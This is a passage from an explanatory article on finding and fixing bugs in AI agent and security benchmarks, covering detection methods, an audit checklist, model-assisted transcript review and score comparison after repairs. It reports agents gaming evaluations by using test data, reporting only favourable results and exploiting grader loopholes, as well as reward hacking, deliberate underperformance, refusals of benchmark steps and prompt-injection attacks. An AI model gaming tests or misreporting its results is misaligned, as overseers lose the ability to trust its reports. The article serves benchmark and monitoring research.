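| Agent Security Bench's harness adds the attacker's tool to the agent's plan | Catches it: replay one plan with and without that tool in the toolkit, and the steps should match | Catches it if the second harness runs plans as written | Catches it only with a script that calls every tool listed in a step |
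| AgentDojo's attack text overwrites a bill | Catches it: insert the text, and the amount and payee should stay the same | Catches it if the second harness puts the text elsewhere | Catches it only if the script has to read the bill |
| Gymnasium's recorder loses the first reward of later episodes | Catches it: repeat an episode, and the totals should match | Catches it: add up the rewards with a separate counter | Catches it with two episodes of known total, but not with one |
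| An observation is one step old | Catches it: change only the latest move, and the latest observation should change | Catches it: compare observations at every step | Catches it if the script lists the correct observations as well as the score |
| The agent can read a file of correct answers | Catches it: change the hidden answers, and no file the agent can read should change | Misses it if both versions contain the file | Catches it with an adversary that searches the files |
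| Nobody can complete the task | Misses it: the related runs fail too | Catches it only if the task works in the second version | Catches it with a reference solution, if there is one |

A sensible demonstration can easily miss a bug. In the bill example from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, the agent has to find the amount and the account in the file, but a recorded solution already contains both. It would make the correct payment and pass, even though the bill no longer contains the payment details. A person who had to read the file would notice immediately that they were missing.

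A test with a scripted agent could similarly miss the bug involving the attacker's tool. An agent that follows a fixed plan would never call the extra tool, so the grader would correctly report no attack. The bug affects the verdict only when an agent uses whatever tools the harness lists.

Impossible tasks are the hardest for every method to detect. A reference solution proves that a task is possible, but the lack of one doesn't prove that it's impossible, which is how so many unexploitable programs got into ExploitGym. The test for leaked answers, which changes the hidden answers, also misses solutions published on the internet.

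The table also overstates how well all three methods work, because each test is easy to think of once somebody has described the bug. A fairer experiment would have one person insert the bugs and another, who hasn't seen them, write the tests.

### A checklist applied to ten benchmarks

A checklist of known mistakes is one way to pass on that hindsight. Zhu and colleagues wrote one after studying 17 popular agent benchmarks and earlier reports of faults. It covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting, with questions such as whether the environment clears old data between tasks, whether the agent can access the correct answers, and whether it could pass by guessing.

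They applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. Eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or code. The team chose the ten partly for their popularity and built the checklist partly from their known faults, so seven in ten isn't an estimate of how common such flaws are in benchmarks generally. The effect on scores also varied. Grading errors in WebArena inflated scores by at most 5.2 percentage points, while KernelBench overstated how often agents wrote correct programs by about 31 points, because its tests varied the input's values but not its shape or memory layout.

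The clearest benefit came from CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites through real vulnerabilities. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause if a guess about its contents is right, so a delay confirms the guess. The grader checked only whether the pause command appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by getting the command logged without the database running it. This inflated scores by 32.5 points.

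In another attack, the agent has to trick a website into contacting a forbidden server. Agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the team suspected a bug. The team found that the agents could contact the server themselves, and blocking this direct access lowered success rates by 10 points.

Zhu and colleagues report that the checklist reduced CVE-Bench's overestimation by 33 percentage points overall, and security experts confirmed the result. The effects of the two repairs add up to more than 33 points, so they presumably overlap or apply to different runs. Both bugs made models look more dangerous than they were. The study didn't compare the checklist with an equally careful review without one. Some of the team had also built CVE-Bench, so other developers may find fewer problems using the checklist.

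### Reading the transcripts

Some problems show up only when someone reads what the agent did. One example comes from *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR and other groups. A model did unexpectedly badly on the hacking benchmark Cybench, and the transcripts showed that it had sometimes declined key steps as "too dangerous" or given up halfway. The environment had worked and the grader had correctly recorded failures, so a test of either would have passed. But anyone who took the low score as a measure of hacking skill would have underestimated the model.

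The guide also mentions AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks whose error messages included a folder path containing the word "benchmark". This revealed to the model that it was in a test, and researchers noticed only later. Every final verdict could have been correct and still been weak evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks its actions are real.

Reviewers can't read thousands of long transcripts, so they increasingly have language models read them first. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to search transcripts for behaviour that a user describes. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and used Docent on four of the benchmarks.

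The most important problem found by reading the logs was a leak in an agent program supplied with τ-bench, which showed the model worked examples taken from the test itself. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that program, all of which it excluded. The final scores alone would probably not have revealed the leak.

Reading the logs with Docent also revealed differences that the scores didn't show. Benchmarks for web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while trying. In the airline tasks, agents sometimes charged the wrong card or booked the wrong flights. On three other benchmarks, between 40% and 56% of failed runs hit an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Kapoor and colleagues point out that without these obstacles, the agents might still have failed at a later step.

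People checked samples of Docent's flags and agreed with 87% of 49 on one benchmark, 94% of 36 on another and all 31 on a third. Even 31 correct flags out of 31 only show that the share of false flags is probably below about 10%, by the $3/n$ rule. The team didn't measure how much Docent missed, because that would have meant reading long transcripts with no flags in them. The number of flags therefore can't be turned into a reliable rate of bad behaviour.

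Model reviewers can be very accurate at detecting simple behaviour. Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals by keyword, such as "sorry", and missed many. They then had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories of refusal. Its labels matched a researcher's on 99% of 400 samples, although the guide names both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 as the model used. Refusals are easy to recognise, and subtler behaviour, such as deliberate underperformance, may be much harder to detect. The guide lists basic open questions, including how many transcripts to label by hand, how much accuracy falls as transcripts get longer, and how much the verdicts change if the model reads the same transcript again.

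METR (2025) had been using such monitors without known cases to check them against, so it built MALT, a collection of human-reviewed transcripts. MALT contains runs with reward hacking or deliberate underperformance as well as runs confirmed to be harmless, which lets testers estimate both missed violations and false alarms.

A more recent project made model reviewers a permanent part of the test. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to improve published scientific models. In a pilot with the original code, agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, for example by using the test data or reporting only favourable results. The team then repaired the environments, hid the test data and had a separate agent audit every run. The auditors flagged nothing in the new runs. This result is more convincing because auditors from three model families had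 flagged every known case of cheating in the pilot. But those cases were severe, so the auditors might have missed subtler cheating. The pilot and the final test also didn't use the same set of tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable.

Having a model read the logs costs much less than running the agents. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their runs, which produced model calls totaling 2.5 billion tokens (fragments of text). At the GPT-5 price they list, $1.25 per million tokens read, one pass over everything would cost about $3,100, plus the charge for the model's answers. Each further question might need another pass. The main expense in reviewing the logs is paying people to check what the model flags.

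A transcript also contains only what the harness recorded. In Agent Security Bench, the record made it look as if the agent had chosen the attacker's tool, so even a careful reader could have been misled. Reviewers who agree on the facts can still disagree about what counts as misconduct, which partly explains why audits of Cybench found such different rates of cheating.

### Comparing scores after a fix

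Once a developer has fixed a bug, the old results don't correct themselves. Suppose agent A has a score from the old version of a benchmark and agent B has one from the new version. The difference between them has two parts:

$$S_{\text{new}}(B) - S_{\text{old}}(A) = \big[S_{\text{new}}(B) - S_{\text{new}}(A)\big] + \big[S_{\text{new}}(A) - S_{\text{old}}(A)\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference between the agents, and the second is the effect of the repair on A. Separating them requires running A on the new version.

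On the repaired Agent Security Bench harness, the attack success rate was 9.3% for GPT-4o and 52.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama was worse by 43.6 points. GPT-4o's rate on the original harness was 67.5%, and comparing that figure with Llama's rate on the repaired harness would make Llama look safer by 14.6 points.

If the fix changed only the grader, and the harness saved the agent's actions and the final state, the new grader can score the old runs with almost no extra compute. DeepMind's wall penalty is an example, because the agent never saw it. If the fix changed what the agent saw, as with AgentDojo's bill, the agent has to do the task again.

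Rerunning the same model after a repair may no longer be possible. Kapoor and colleagues found that the host Together AI had replaced one version of DeepSeek R1 with another under the same name, so identical requests reached different models before and after the change. Another service could switch between more and less precise copies of a model from one call to the next. Reruns can also be expensive. The team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on one benchmark because they expected the run to cost about $20,000. They ran most other combinations of model and benchmark only once, which makes a small effect of a repair hard to distinguish from chance.

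To make a safety score traceable, a developer therefore needs to record the versions of the environment, grader and harness as well as the tasks, along with the exact model and the date. When a fix changes scores, the developer also needs to publish the old and new ones for at least a few agents. Keeping the old version available, as the Farama Foundation does with its robot tasks, lets others check how much of a difference in scores comes from the fix.

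Some claims based on a faulty benchmark can still stand. AgentDojo's attack success rate for GPT-4o hardly changed after the benchmark was repaired, but Agent Security Bench's ranking of models no longer held after its repair. A finding that an agent rarely broke the rules still stands if the bug only added false alarms, but if the bug hid violations, the finding has no support until someone reruns or regrades the test.

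### Repairing a benchmark or retiring it

The main argument for repairing a benchmark rather than replacing it is that the replacement has bugs too, which nobody has found yet. A benchmark that several teams have audited has some known error rates, and rerunning a few old agents after the repair preserves the comparison with earlier results. Just two local changes to CVE-Bench removed most of a large error. But repair can take a lot of work. Zhong and colleagues reproduced each task's published result before admitting the task, and two people checked each repaired environment. Three of their 20 benchmarks had been released without all the code needed for training.

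The case for retiring a benchmark is strongest when the fault isn't in the code. A developer can move an answer file to another machine, but can't remove solutions from the internet or from a model that has already memorised them. Correcting the grader also doesn't help if nearly every model gets full marks. If the agent and the grader share a process, repairing the benchmark properly amounts to building a new one.

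Researchers can also keep using a benchmark after a repaired version is available. Kapoor and colleagues used the original τ-bench even though its successor, τ²-bench, had fixed several known problems, and they planned to switch later. As long as both versions are in use under similar names, readers will treat their scores as comparable when they aren't.

If a fault is confined to a grader or a task, repair seems the better choice, provided that the developer regrades or reruns the old agents. If the answers are public or scores are near the maximum, repair mostly prolongs the use of a score that no longer measures much. Even then, it makes sense to keep the old code and transcripts, because without them no one can tell whether a bug discovered later affected earlier claims based on them.
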